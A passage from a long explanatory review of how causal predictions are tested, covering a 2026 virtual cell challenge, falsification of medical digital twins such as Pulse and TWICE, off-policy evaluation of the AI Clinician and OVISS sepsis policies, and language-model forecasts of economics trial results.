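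Weighting also has drawbacks. If only the 20 changed genes count, a model can wrongly predict changes in hundreds of others without penalty. Palla also points out that scores under both proposals depend on which other interventions are in the dataset, so they are hard to compare across datasets. And a biologist usually wants to know what a cell will do, not how its reaction differs from the average reaction to other interventions.

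The laboratory result can't settle this dispute, because both sides accept it. Even when the true answer is known, whoever designs a test has to decide which errors matter. Someone looking for a drug that raises one protein needs the prediction for that protein's gene to be right and may not care about the rest, while someone worried about side effects needs to know which genes won't change.

### The 2026 challenge

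Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) set a harder task. The organizers silenced genes in six cell lines from different tissues, using three for the public leaderboard and three for the final test. Contestants received no training data, only measurements of untreated cells from each line and a list of the genes to silence, though they could train their models on any other data they had. The final ranking combined six measures to discourage teams from exploiting a single score.

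Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA sequencing machines, announced its victory on November 19. *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, gives the scores. Illumina scored 0.440. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, scored 0.335, and a team from the drug company Xaira scored 0.326. Only 0.02 separated second place from seventh.

The cell lines in the test were new to the models, but 298 of the 300 genes had already been silenced in published experiments on two other cell lines. The top five teams all started from real results in other cells and adjusted them to the new ones. Illumina used its own atlas of more than 200 cell lines, and FlowState combined 222 public datasets. Xaira had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but still blended the model's output with existing experimental results.

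Borrowing results in this way works for the responses that cells have in common. DeepTech reports that the Arc Institute measured how similar the effects of silencing the same gene were in different cell lines. The measured effects had a similarity of 0.55, but the effects predicted by the ten best models on the leaderboard had similarities between 0.77 and 0.89. The models had learned much of the response that cell lines share, but too little about how their responses differ. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said that the models did not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line. Such a measurement is therefore a more demanding baseline than an average.

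The models also predicted too many changes. On the leaderboard's cell lines, silencing a gene typically changed between 22 and 44 others significantly, but Illumina won with a model that typically predicted about 500. Small differences in rank mean little. Two sets of predictions with identical averages could differ by 0.004 in the final score just because of how a team generated individual cells around those averages, and third and fourth place were only about 0.002 apart.

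On December 1, Google DeepMind and its partners published CellGemma, a model that does beat predicting the average response. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, trained it to predict how each response differs from that average. Across 32 held-out tests, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal on their chosen measure, compared with 33% for the average and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

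The team also tried CellGemma on a practical problem. Some thyroid cancers have too little of a protein called GPNMB for engineered immune cells to recognize them. The team used the model to search 15,000 compounds for ones that might raise GPNMB levels, then ran laboratory tests on candidates that were absent from its training data. Some compounds raised GPNMB levels and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. The team chose what to measure based on what the compounds were meant to do. Judging how much the model helped requires knowing how often compounds chosen without it would have worked as well.

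## A simulated patient: refuting a digital twin with hospital records

Biologists can run the experiment that a virtual cell is supposed to predict, but doctors can't try several treatments on the same intensive-care patient and keep the best result. Some researchers want to give doctors a simulator of the patient to try the treatments on instead. Engineers build such simulators for aircraft and factories and call them digital twins. With a digital twin of Maria, the patient in the first section, a doctor could simulate Monday to Friday once with the drug and once without it, and get a prediction of the outcome nobody can observe.

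Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues set a more modest standard in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023). They call a twin correct if, for patients who start out alike, its simulated outcomes under any sequence of treatments have the same distribution as the outcomes those patients would really have if given those treatments. The twin's output is therefore an interventional prediction about patients like Maria, not a counterfactual prediction about Maria herself.

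Even this standard is hard to check. Simulating the treatment that real patients received and comparing the results can make an accurate twin look wrong. Cornish and colleagues explain why with an example about cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends a car with worn pads into a skid. Drivers know how old their pads are and avoid braking hard on worn ones, so hard braking nearly always works in the data, which don't include the pads' age. A twin that simulates every car with new pads will therefore match the data better than one that is right about the whole fleet. Doctors likewise choose treatments based partly on things they notice about patients but never write down.

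Cornish and colleagues show that even an infinite number of records could not prove a twin correct without an extra assumption such as unconfoundedness. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the standard engineering checks for medical twins. Cornish and colleagues therefore try to prove twins wrong.

### What the records can rule out

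Suppose a hospital measures health on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave a treatment to 60% of its patients, and they averaged 70 afterwards. We want to know what the average would have been if it had treated everyone. The treated patients contribute 0.6 × 70 = 42 to that average. Nobody knows how the other 40% would have done, but they can't score below 0 or above 100, so they contribute between 0 and 40. The average must therefore lie between 42 and 82.

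A twin that predicts an average of 88 is therefore wrong, because for 88 to be right, the untreated patients would have to average 115. A prediction of 60 falls within the bounds, but so do 45 and 80, so falling within them doesn't confirm a twin. The argument needs no assumption about hidden confounders, because the bounds already allow for the largest bias that confounders could cause.

The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. If a share p of patients received the treatment, the bounds cover a fraction 1 − p of the scale. They can't be narrowed without further assumptions, because the records fit equally well whether the untreated patients would all have scored 0 or all have scored 100 if treated.

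The distance between a prediction and the recorded average is a poor guide to whether the twin is wrong. If 95% of patients received the treatment and averaged 70, the bounds run from 66.5 to 71.5, which rules out a prediction of 73. If only 30% received it, with the same average, the bounds run from 21 to 91, which does not rule out a prediction of 88.

These bounds also test the outcome under one treatment, not the treatment effect. Suppose the 40% who went untreated averaged 50. By the same reasoning, the average if nobody were treated lies between 20 and 80, so the average effect lies between 42 − 80 = −38 and 82 − 20 = 62. With two options, this range always spans 100 points and includes zero, so worst-case bounds alone can never show that a treatment has any effect on average.

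### Several treatments in a row

Doctors in intensive care make new decisions every hour, and the bounds widen with each one. If 60% of patients get a treatment in any given hour, regardless of what they got before, only 36% get it two hours in a row and 13% get it four hours in a row. If the average outcome for that 13% is 70, the average if everyone got all four doses could be anywhere from 9 to 96, which would rule out almost no predictions.

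To narrow them, Cornish and colleagues look for groups of patients whom doctors mostly treat alike. Here is an invented example with 100 patients and a twin that simulates giving fluids in each of two hours:

- In the first hour, 90 patients get fluids and 10 don't.
- Of those 90, 40 then have low blood pressure, and 36 of the 40 get fluids again.
- Of the other 50, only 4 get fluids again.

Of the 100 patients, 40 got both doses. If they average 70, Manski's bounds run from 28 to 88. The bounds are narrower for patients whose blood pressure would be low after a first dose. Forty patients certainly belong to this group. The 10 who never had a first dose might belong, so Cornish and colleagues include them all and allow their outcomes to be as low or as high as possible. Of these 50 patients, 36 (72%) got both doses. If those 36 also average 70, the bounds run from 50.4 to 78.4. A prediction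 of 85 would be within the bounds if made for all patients, but too high if made for the low-pressure group.

This helps only when doctors mostly agree on what to do. Every patient who leaves the sequence early stays in the count with an unknown outcome, so the bounds are still wide for long or unusual sequences.

### Testing the Pulse simulator

Cornish and colleagues tried their method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body used in medical training and research. Earlier checks had compared its output with the medical literature and expert opinion.

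The real patient data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study selected 11,677 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and followed each for four hours. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Dividing the doses of each treatment into five bands gives 25 possible combinations per hour, or 390,625 possible sequences over four hours.

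The team used 583 of the patients to decide which predictions to test, and considered only treatment sequences that at least one of those patients had received. They kept the other 11,094 for the tests, so that they never tested a hypothesis on the data they had used to choose it. They grouped patients by sex, age and whether the measurement in question, such as blood sodium, was high or low at each hour.

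Blood sodium has no natural minimum and maximum, so the team set limits at the 20th and 80th percentiles for similar patients. For both real and simulated patients, they counted any value beyond a limit as equal to that limit. This produced 721 predictions to test, each with two hypotheses: that Pulse's average was not below the lower bound, and that it was not above the upper bound.

With 1,442 hypotheses and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about 72 refutations of a perfect simulator. The team therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which ranks the results by p-value, the probability of getting evidence at least as strong as that observed against a hypothesis if it is true. To count as a refutation, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/1,442, or about 0.00003, the next below 0.05/1,441, and so on until one misses its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one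 false refutation to 5% or less.

The records refuted 85 of the 1,442 hypotheses. With Manski's original bounds, which ignore how patients were doing along the way, they refuted only 22 of 690.

| Measurement | Hypotheses | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Blood chloride | 94 | 24 |
| Blood sodium | 94 | 21 |
| Blood potassium | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Five others | 498 | 17 |
| Remaining five, including heart rate | 576 | 0 |

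Pulse consistently predicted chloride levels and skin temperatures that were too low and sodium and glucose levels that were too high, so its developers know which outputs to investigate. Comparing its predictions directly with the records would have been misleading. In one pair of tests on blood bicarbonate, Pulse came closer to the recorded averages in the group where the bounds refuted it than in the group where they did not.

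The results show less about how well Pulse simulates treatment. The version that Cornish and colleagues tested lets users enter a patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate, but starts everything else at default values. Of the 85 refutations, 83 concern measurements that users can't enter. Pulse may therefore get chloride wrong because it starts from the wrong level, not because it simulates the effect of fluids incorrectly. Its numbers are wrong for these patients either way, but a better starting value might be enough to correct them.

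### Using a small trial

A randomized trial allows a sharper test because it measures the treatment effect directly, without worst-case assumptions about untreated patients. But many trials are small or exclude the patients a doctor wants to know about. In *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation*, Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2022) start with several non-randomized studies that cover all patient groups and a trial that covers only some. They compare each study with the trial in the groups they share and discard any study whose estimates differ from the trial's by more than chance would explain. For the groups outside the trial, they report an interval wide enough to contain the intervals of all the remaining studies.

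They tested this on the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a trial of hormone therapy after menopause alongside a non-randomized study. They made biased versions of the non-randomized study by leaving out selected women, hid the trial's results for some groups, and tried to recover them in 1,184 cases. The method kept the original study 99% of the time. Its intervals contained the hidden trial estimate in 45% of cases, about the same as always using the original study (44%). Intervals from the standard way of pooling all the studies contained it in only 3%. A rate of 45% looks poor for intervals meant to be right 95% of the time, but the trial's estimates for small groups are themselves imprecise.

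The method works only if at least one study is right about every group, including those outside the trial. A study could also match the trial on married women but be wrong about single women, and comparing it with the trial would not reveal the error.

With plenty of data, a yes-or-no test has the opposite problem, because it will reject a study whose bias is too small to matter. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates how strong the hidden confounding must be. Its measure, Γ, limits how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of treatment among patients with the same recorded features. A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, a hidden factor can at most double or halve the odds, so a patient who seems to have had a 50% chance of treatment may really have had anything from 33% to 67%.

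Each value of Γ gives a range of possible effects. Suppose a non-randomized study allows an effect of 8 to 16 points when Γ is 1.5 and 5 to 19 points when it is 2, and the trial finds 6. Unless the difference is due to chance, Γ must be above 1.5. For the Windows feature, researchers could use sensitivity analysis only to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to erase the effect. With a trial, researchers can show that hidden confounding of at least a certain strength exists, provided that patients with the same recorded features respond alike in both studies. Because a serious bias in a small group can disappear in the average, *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to estimate a minimum for the worst bias in any subgroup.

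### What surviving a test is worth

More than 1,300 of the hypotheses about Pulse survived, but that is weak evidence in its favour. Cornish and colleagues had allowed for sampling error with a formula that holds for any sample size but is very conservative. When they switched to bootstrapping, an approximate method that resamples the data, the number of refutations rose from 85 to 281. At least 196 hypotheses had therefore survived the first test because it was so conservative.

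Trials don't remove this difficulty. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* that a trial can refute a model's predictions for particular kinds of patient but can't validate them without further assumptions. If a model is wrong only about patients with a combination of features found in one in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 participants has about a 1% chance of including even one of them. A larger trial might catch this error but would miss an equally bad one in a still rarer group. For the same reason, a trial can set a minimum for the strength of hidden confounding but not a useful maximum.

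Cornish and colleagues accept that survival proves nothing. They would rather draw no conclusion than a misleading one, and a refutation is still useful because it identifies outputs that doctors shouldn't rely on. Survival means more when the bounds are narrow. A twin that stays between 66.5 and 71.5 has passed a much harder test than one that stays between 21 and 91, so a report that a twin survived should include the bounds.

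Researchers can then add assumptions one at a time and see what each one rules out. In the first example, suppose doctors are confident that the untreated patients would have averaged within 20 points of the treated ones if they had been treated. The untreated patients would then contribute between 0.4 × 50 = 20 and 0.4 × 90 = 36 points to the overall average, which narrows the bounds to between 62 and 78. The prediction of 60 is now outside the bounds, but this refutes the twin only for people who accept the assumption.

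Fawkes and colleagues take this route by assuming that a model's error changes gradually from one kind of patient to the next, which rules out sudden large errors in tiny groups. They tested the method on a semi-synthetic version of the infant-health data, with errors generated to fit the assumption. Even so, their 95% intervals contained the true effect only 83% of the time.

In *CaMeWM*, Gao, He and colleagues (2026) go further and assume unconfoundedness. Their twin generates follow-up scans of liver patients' tumours under different treatments and recommends the treatment with the longest predicted survival. From 79 cases, they estimate that following its advice would add an average of 9.6 weeks of life over three years, with an interval from 0.6 to 18.1 weeks. They acknowledge that the method fails if the records omit a confounder. Without the assumption, worst-case bounds could not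 rule out a gain of zero.

### A twin trained on the records

Worst-case bounds can refute a simulator like Pulse when its output is too far from the records, but they can't refute a twin that reproduces the records perfectly, including their confounding. In the first example, a twin's prediction of 70, the recorded average among treated patients, falls within the bounds no matter what share of patients the hospital treated.

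Many newer medical twins learn to do that. For *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, much as developers train a language model on text. The model simulates 50 continuations of a patient's record. Its forecast for an event, such as a fall in blood pressure, is the share of continuations that contain it. Given one patient who had an event and one who didn't, TWICE gave a higher probability to the patient who had it 84% of the time, on average across 19 kinds of outcome. That matched the best of 144 models trained specifically to predict those outcomes. TWICE and the best of those models also performed about equally well on MIMIC-IV, a newer edition of the Boston database.

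Lyu and colleagues tested whether TWICE had learned what treatments do by inserting drug orders into patients' records and comparing the simulated futures with and without those orders. They chose drugs whose effects doctors already know.

| Patient's problem | Drug order added | Known effect | Change in TWICE's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | Insulin | Lowers potassium | Chance of potassium below 5.5 up 1.8 points |
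| High potassium | Potassium chloride | Raises potassium | Chance of potassium below 5.5 up 1.3 points |
| High potassium | Insulin | Lowers blood sugar | Chance of low blood sugar up 3.1 points |
| Low blood pressure | Norepinephrine | Raises blood pressure | Chance of adequate pressure down 1.4 points |

TWICE correctly predicted insulin's side effect, and its predictions barely changed with pantoprazole, a stomach drug used as a negative control because it should not affect any of these measurements. But it also predicted that giving potassium to patients who already have too much would help almost as much as insulin. In four situations where Lyu and colleagues compared the right treatment with its opposite, the opposite treatment never made the forecast worse.

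The likely reason is that TWICE uses an order as evidence about the patient. A doctor who prescribes potassium just after a high reading may have good reason to think the reading is false, such as a damaged blood sample. Doctors give norepinephrine to patients whose blood pressure is low and not recovering. Side effects are easier to learn because doctors seldom prescribe a drug for its side effects, so the order reveals less about them in advance.

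Testing known opposites can therefore expose an error that accurate forecasts hide, but only for treatments that doctors already understand. For less obvious effects, Lyu and colleagues compared TWICE with two trials. In RECOVERY, the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients, with a rate ratio of 0.64, but TWICE predicted a risk ratio of 0.95. In ROSE, a drug that paralyses the muscles made no difference to deaths from severe lung failure, and TWICE also predicted no difference. However, no single drug order in these two tests, including pantoprazole, changed TWICE's predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 points. Its match with ROSE is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because it would have matched any trial that found no effect.

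## The AI Clinician: estimating how well an AI's own treatment advice would work

A digital twin predicts what each treatment would do, and the doctor chooses between them. Other programs recommend a treatment, so their developers have to estimate what would happen if doctors followed the advice. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described a program that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). They estimated that far more patients would survive if doctors followed its recommendations, although no doctor had yet used it to treat a patient.

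### How the program chooses a dose

The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 admissions in the Boston intensive-care records that Cornish and colleagues also used to test Pulse. Its developers split up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 measurements. An algorithm then grouped similar blocks into 750 states. In each state, the program can choose among 25 actions, each a combination of fluid and vasopressor doses.

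For every state and action, the developers counted which states patients moved to next. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned 100 points, and one who died lost 100. The value of action a in state s is the average score to expect after taking that action and then choosing the best action in every later block:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′)]

T(s′ | s, a) is the share of patients who moved to state s′. R(s′) is the score for reaching s′, which is 0 unless the patient's stay ends there. The 0.99 makes later outcomes count slightly less. The program recommends the action with the highest value. This way of learning a series of decisions from rewards is called reinforcement learning, and the resulting decision rule is called a policy.

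The developers evaluated the policy on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals, this time using death in hospital as the outcome. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given, and patients would have received vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%. The estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' decisions and 84.5 for the policy's. A value of 84.5 means that about 8% of patients die if the 0.99 is ignored, and fewer if it is included. In reality 16.4% died, so the advice appeared to prevent at least half of the deaths.

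Komorowski and colleagues also reported that patients died least often when their doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues had already found this comparison unreliable in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), work that three of the AI Clinician's developers took part in. Gottesman's group trained a similar program on the Boston records and got the same pattern, but they got nearly the same pattern for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to do well.

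### Weighting the records

The estimate of 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation by importance weighting. This extends the propensity weighting in the first section to a series of decisions, and relies on patients whom doctors happened to treat as the new policy would have. Let π_b(a | s) be the probability that doctors choose action a in state s, and π_e(a | s) the probability that the new policy chooses it. A patient's weight is the product of the ratios for every step t of the stay:

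w = Π π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

The policy's estimated value is the average of weight times outcome over all N patients:

V = (1/N) Σ w_n R_n

If the policy recommends exactly one action at each step, the ratio is zero whenever the doctor did something else, and the patient drops out of the calculation. Suppose 17,000 records have ten steps each, and doctors matched the advice half the time at each step. About one record in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 follows the advice throughout, which leaves about 17 patients, each counted 1,024 times. If all 17 survived, the estimated survival rate would be 17 × 1,024 / 17,000, or 102%.

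Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N prevents impossible answers like this one. The AI Clinician's developers used this version, called weighted importance sampling. It is biased in small samples but becomes accurate as matching records accumulate. If 14 of the 17 patients survived, the method gives a survival rate of 82%. One more death would lower the estimate by 6 points, and the 95% interval extends about 18 points either way.

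The developers avoided weights of exactly zero by assuming that the program would take its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. Weights can still become very small. If doctors take the recommended action half the time and some other action 10% of the time, a single block of that other action makes a patient's weight about 475 times smaller than a block of the recommended action would.

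The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

(Σw)² / Σw²

Ten patients with equal weights count as ten. If one has a weight of 9 and the others have weights of 1, they count as only 18² / 90 = 3.6. Gottesman and colleagues instead counted the patients with a weight above zero in their own test data and found an average of 25 out of 3,855. Those 25 had stayed for an average of 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate depended on a few people with unusually short stays. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment in each state matched only 167 patients.

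A doubly robust version, like the one Young and Dillon used for the Windows feature, adds a model's predictions. It works backwards from the last block:

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × [r_t + γV_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

V̂(s_t) is the model's prediction of how well the policy would do from this point, and Q̂(s_t, a_t) is its prediction given the action the doctor took. ρ_t is the ratio for this step, r_t is the score earned in it, and γ is the discount for later outcomes. When the doctor departs from the advice, ρ_t is zero and only the model's prediction V̂(s_t) remains. Because so few patients match, the estimate is largely the model's prediction of how well its own policy would do.

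In the data that Gottesman and colleagues used, the model's estimate of its own policy's value was far too high. It was about 70, although with their discount and a stay of typical length, saving every patient would have earned only about 50. The doubly robust estimate was higher for the program than for the doctors, but this advantage disappeared when they used weighting without a model.

### Scoring predictions under a policy

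The same weights can test a prediction about what would happen under a policy. In an invented example, a model predicts that 20% of patients would die if doctors gave nobody a vasopressor. A hospital has 100 mild and 100 severe cases, and its doctors withheld the drug from 80 of the mild and 20 of the severe. Of these 100 untreated patients, 20 died (8 mild and 12 severe cases). That matches the predicted 20%, so the model looks accurate.

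But with propensity weights, each untreated mild patient counts as 1.25 people and each severe one as 5, so the deaths add up to 10 + 60 = 70 out of 200, and the right prediction was 35%. Researchers can also score individual predictions by weighting the squared error of each patient's predicted risk in the same way. A later section uses similar weights to score forecasters when a decision-maker tries only one option.

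### Why the advice can look better than it is

Weighting assumes unconfoundedness among patients in the same state. Each of the 750 states describes only the current four hours, so a patient whose blood pressure is falling can share a state with one whose pressure is recovering. Doctors treat the two differently, so the trend is a confounder even though the hospital recorded it.

Suppose a state contains 50 recovering and 50 worsening patients, and doctors give a vasopressor to 10 of the recovering and 40 of the worsening. The drug has no effect on the recovering patients, 10% of whom die either way, but it cuts deaths among the worsening from 50% to 40%. Then 17 of the 50 treated patients die (34%), but only 9 of the 50 untreated (18%). Treating everyone would result in fewer deaths than treating nobody (25% instead of 30%), yet the program would learn to treat nobody. Off-policy evaluation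 with the same states would also wrongly rate treating nobody as better, because it compares the same two groups.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value adds another error. Suppose all 25 actions in a state lead to 80% survival. Doctors have used five of them on 1,000 patients each and the other 20 on ten patients each. The estimates for the five common actions will be close to 80%. For a rare action, the chance that all ten patients survived is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 20 has a perfect record. If one does, the program will recommend an action with a perfect record and estimate its survival rate at 100% instead of 80%.

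The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even if each is right on average (in general, E[max Q̂(a)] ≥ max E[Q̂(a)], where Q̂(a) is the estimated value of action a). The error tends to be largest where there are the least data. It also spreads to earlier actions, because the estimated value of each action includes the highest estimate in the next state. Gottesman and colleagues saw a likely result of this when their programs tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. The programs did so because nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, while there was almost no record of what happened without it.

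One remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and value it with another. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an earlier sepsis program that used one such method, double DQN. The AI Clinician's developers instead ignored any move between states that appeared fewer than five times in their data. They also built 500 versions of the program, kept the one that did best on Boston records it had not learned from, and evaluated it on records from the other hospitals. Using new records removes overestimates due to chance, but confounding remains if doctors everywhere give more drugs to patients who are getting worse.

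### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in most of the original paper's 500 versions, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. They argued that when a patient in one of the hardest cases dies despite the best available care, the death lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the score of a program that recommended something else.

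Dropping those patients would not in itself bias the estimate if the states captured everything that mattered, because the patients who matched the advice would then include a proportionate share of hard cases. The objection is serious because the states probably leave out something that matters.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-treatment policy scores well because only the healthiest patients received treatment that matches it. They argued that the AI Clinician can't benefit in that way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the program had simply learned to withhold treatment, but they also concede that the method can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors. And even if a policy isn't close to no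 treatment, the patients whose treatment matches it could still be the healthier ones within each state.

They also noted that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That is often enough to judge a single action but not a series of them. If doctors took the recommended action 5% of the time in each of three consecutive blocks, only about two of the 17,083 patients would have received it in all three. In another check, they used their model to simulate 2.5 million patients and got a death rate of 22.47%, compared with the actual 22.5%. But the simulated doctors made the same choices as the real ones, so the match is little evidence of how other choices would affect patients.

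Jeter and colleagues had also rebuilt the program using data from 5,366 patients who received both treatments. They described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours while the program recommended nothing. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that a single unusual case proves little. Both groups agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready to treat anyone, and its developers had called for prospective trials from the start.

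### An online shop that can check the answer

Off-policy evaluation is much easier to trust when a computer chose the actions at random. In 2019 the Japanese fashion shop ZOZOTOWN ran two policies side by side to decide which items to show visitors. One chose at random, and the other favoured items that seemed likely to attract clicks. The shop recorded the probability of each choice, and researchers later released the records as the Open Bandit data.

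Anyone can use the random policy's records to estimate the other policy's click rate, then compare the estimate with the rate that policy achieved. Suppose the random policy shows each of 80 items equally often, and the other policy shows one coat 20% of the time. A click on that coat in the random records then has a weight of 0.2 / (1/80) = 16. Because the draw was random, no hidden confounder can distort the estimate. Each display can also count as a single decision, so weights don't multiply over ten steps.

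Success in the shop shows that a method can correct for known differences between two policies. In a hospital, researchers must first estimate how likely doctors were to choose each treatment, and they can't check the result against the AI policy's actual outcomes because nobody has used that policy.

### Vasopressin and the trials since

Later programs address narrower decisions. When norepinephrine alone doesn't raise a patient's blood pressure enough, doctors may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program called OVISS on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to decide every hour whether to start vasopressin. Among 10,217 patients elsewhere, the program recommended vasopressin for 87%, while doctors had given it to 31%. The program also tended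 to recommend starting at a lower dose of norepinephrine than doctors did. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the program's recommendations (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

This study also analyzed old records. *ABC'S of AI* calls for caution because the benefit is larger than randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest. Together, those trials give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). The gap is smaller than it looks, because an odds ratio exaggerates a change in risk when deaths are common. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 lowers that to 35%, a relative risk of 0.88, just inside the trials' interval. The trials also tested whether to give the drug, while OVISS is mainly about when to give it. In the CHEST Physician article *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis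 reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care specialist Natalie Achamallah said that the study does not show that the program decides better than doctors.

Trials have since begun to test the timing of vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. It compares starting vasopressin when patients are on a low dose of other vasopressors with waiting until that dose is four times as high. Hospitals switch between the two thresholds, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a pilot with 300 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, which tests whether software in the medical records system can randomize patients to early or standard timing. Neither trial gives doctors OVISS's advice.

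*Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 19, 2026) reported that earlier vasopressin does not reduce deaths. OVISS could still help by picking the right moment for each patient, but a large benefit is less likely because its advice is close to giving everyone vasopressin earlier. It recommends the drug for 87% of patients, usually at a lower norepinephrine dose than the dose at which doctors started it.

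Similar evidence exists about the AI Clinician's average advice, which was to give less fluid and more vasopressor. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed two large randomized trials in which doctors started vasopressors early and restricted fluids. These patients received 1.1 to 2.1 litres less fluid in the first day, but neither trial found a benefit on its main outcome. Among non-randomized studies of early vasopressors, four found fewer deaths, one found more and three found no association.

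Another kind of experiment tests how doctors respond to advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) began with an off-policy evaluation of their own sepsis program on 6,928 patients. The program's advice scored 3 points higher than the doctors' decisions overall, but 3 points lower for patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems. The shortfall against the doctors could be due to chance, but the program did significantly worse on these patients than on the rest.

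They then gave 228 critical-care doctors up to six difficult written cases, for which five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Without advice, the doctors chose a treatment with the best rating 47% of the time. Doctors who saw the program's single recommendation did so 56% of the time, though always following it would have produced a top-rated choice only 32% of the time. When the advice was poor, they often chose a better neighbouring dose. The difference between 47% and 56% could be due to chance, and expert ratings are not patient outcomes. Still, the experiment shows that the effect of giving doctors advice can be quite different from what off-policy evaluation estimates, which is what would happen if they always followed it.

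A direct test would randomize which patients' doctors see the advice, then compare deaths. Trials that randomize when treatment starts can also make off-policy evaluation more reliable. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants for VASSPR, in which the hospital's threshold for starting vasopressin when a patient arrives is randomly assigned from two options. If a program chose between those thresholds for each patient, about half of the participants would have been assigned the one it recommends, however ill they were, and each of them would count about twice instead of 1,024 times.

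## Language models that forecast the results of economics trials

Off-policy evaluation can't estimate the effect of an action nobody has taken yet, but a language model can forecast that effect from a description of the action. Researchers can check these forecasts against trials whose results came out after the model's training data ended. Vivalt (2026) did this in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* with studies on subjects as different as AI tutoring, savings in Kenya and admission to nursing homes.

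Many economists register a plan before they run a trial, describing whom they will study, what they will do and what they will measure. Vivalt collected plans from two public registries and kept those whose findings first appeared in 2026. Two language models turned the plans into questions without seeing the results. One question was how much a set of pricing schemes would change the percentage of a shop's visitors who buy something. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the questions without web access, giving an average forecast and a range for each.

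Vivalt converted every effect into standard deviations to compare purchases with test scores. If 10% of visitors normally buy something, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no outcome is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so a rise of 3 percentage points is an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

### Nine questions in ten dropped out

The plans behind 39 papers produced 14,103 questions, but only 1,459 of them, from 36 papers, made it into the main analysis.

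| Requirement | Questions left | Possible effect on measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The plan supports a numerical question | 14,103 | Detailed plans may be easier to forecast from |
| The paper reports a matching number | 5,307 | Authors may leave out outcomes that did not change |
| The number converts to standard deviations | 3,171 | No obvious direction |
| The number is a treatment effect | 3,068 | Little |
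| The result answers the same question | 1,519 | Removes trials that departed from their plans |
| The question is not about how the effect varies with a continuous trait | 1,459 | Almost none, as Vivalt checked |

The second requirement removes the most questions. If authors tend to leave out outcomes that didn't change, the remaining effects are larger than usual, which makes a forecast of zero look less accurate than it should.

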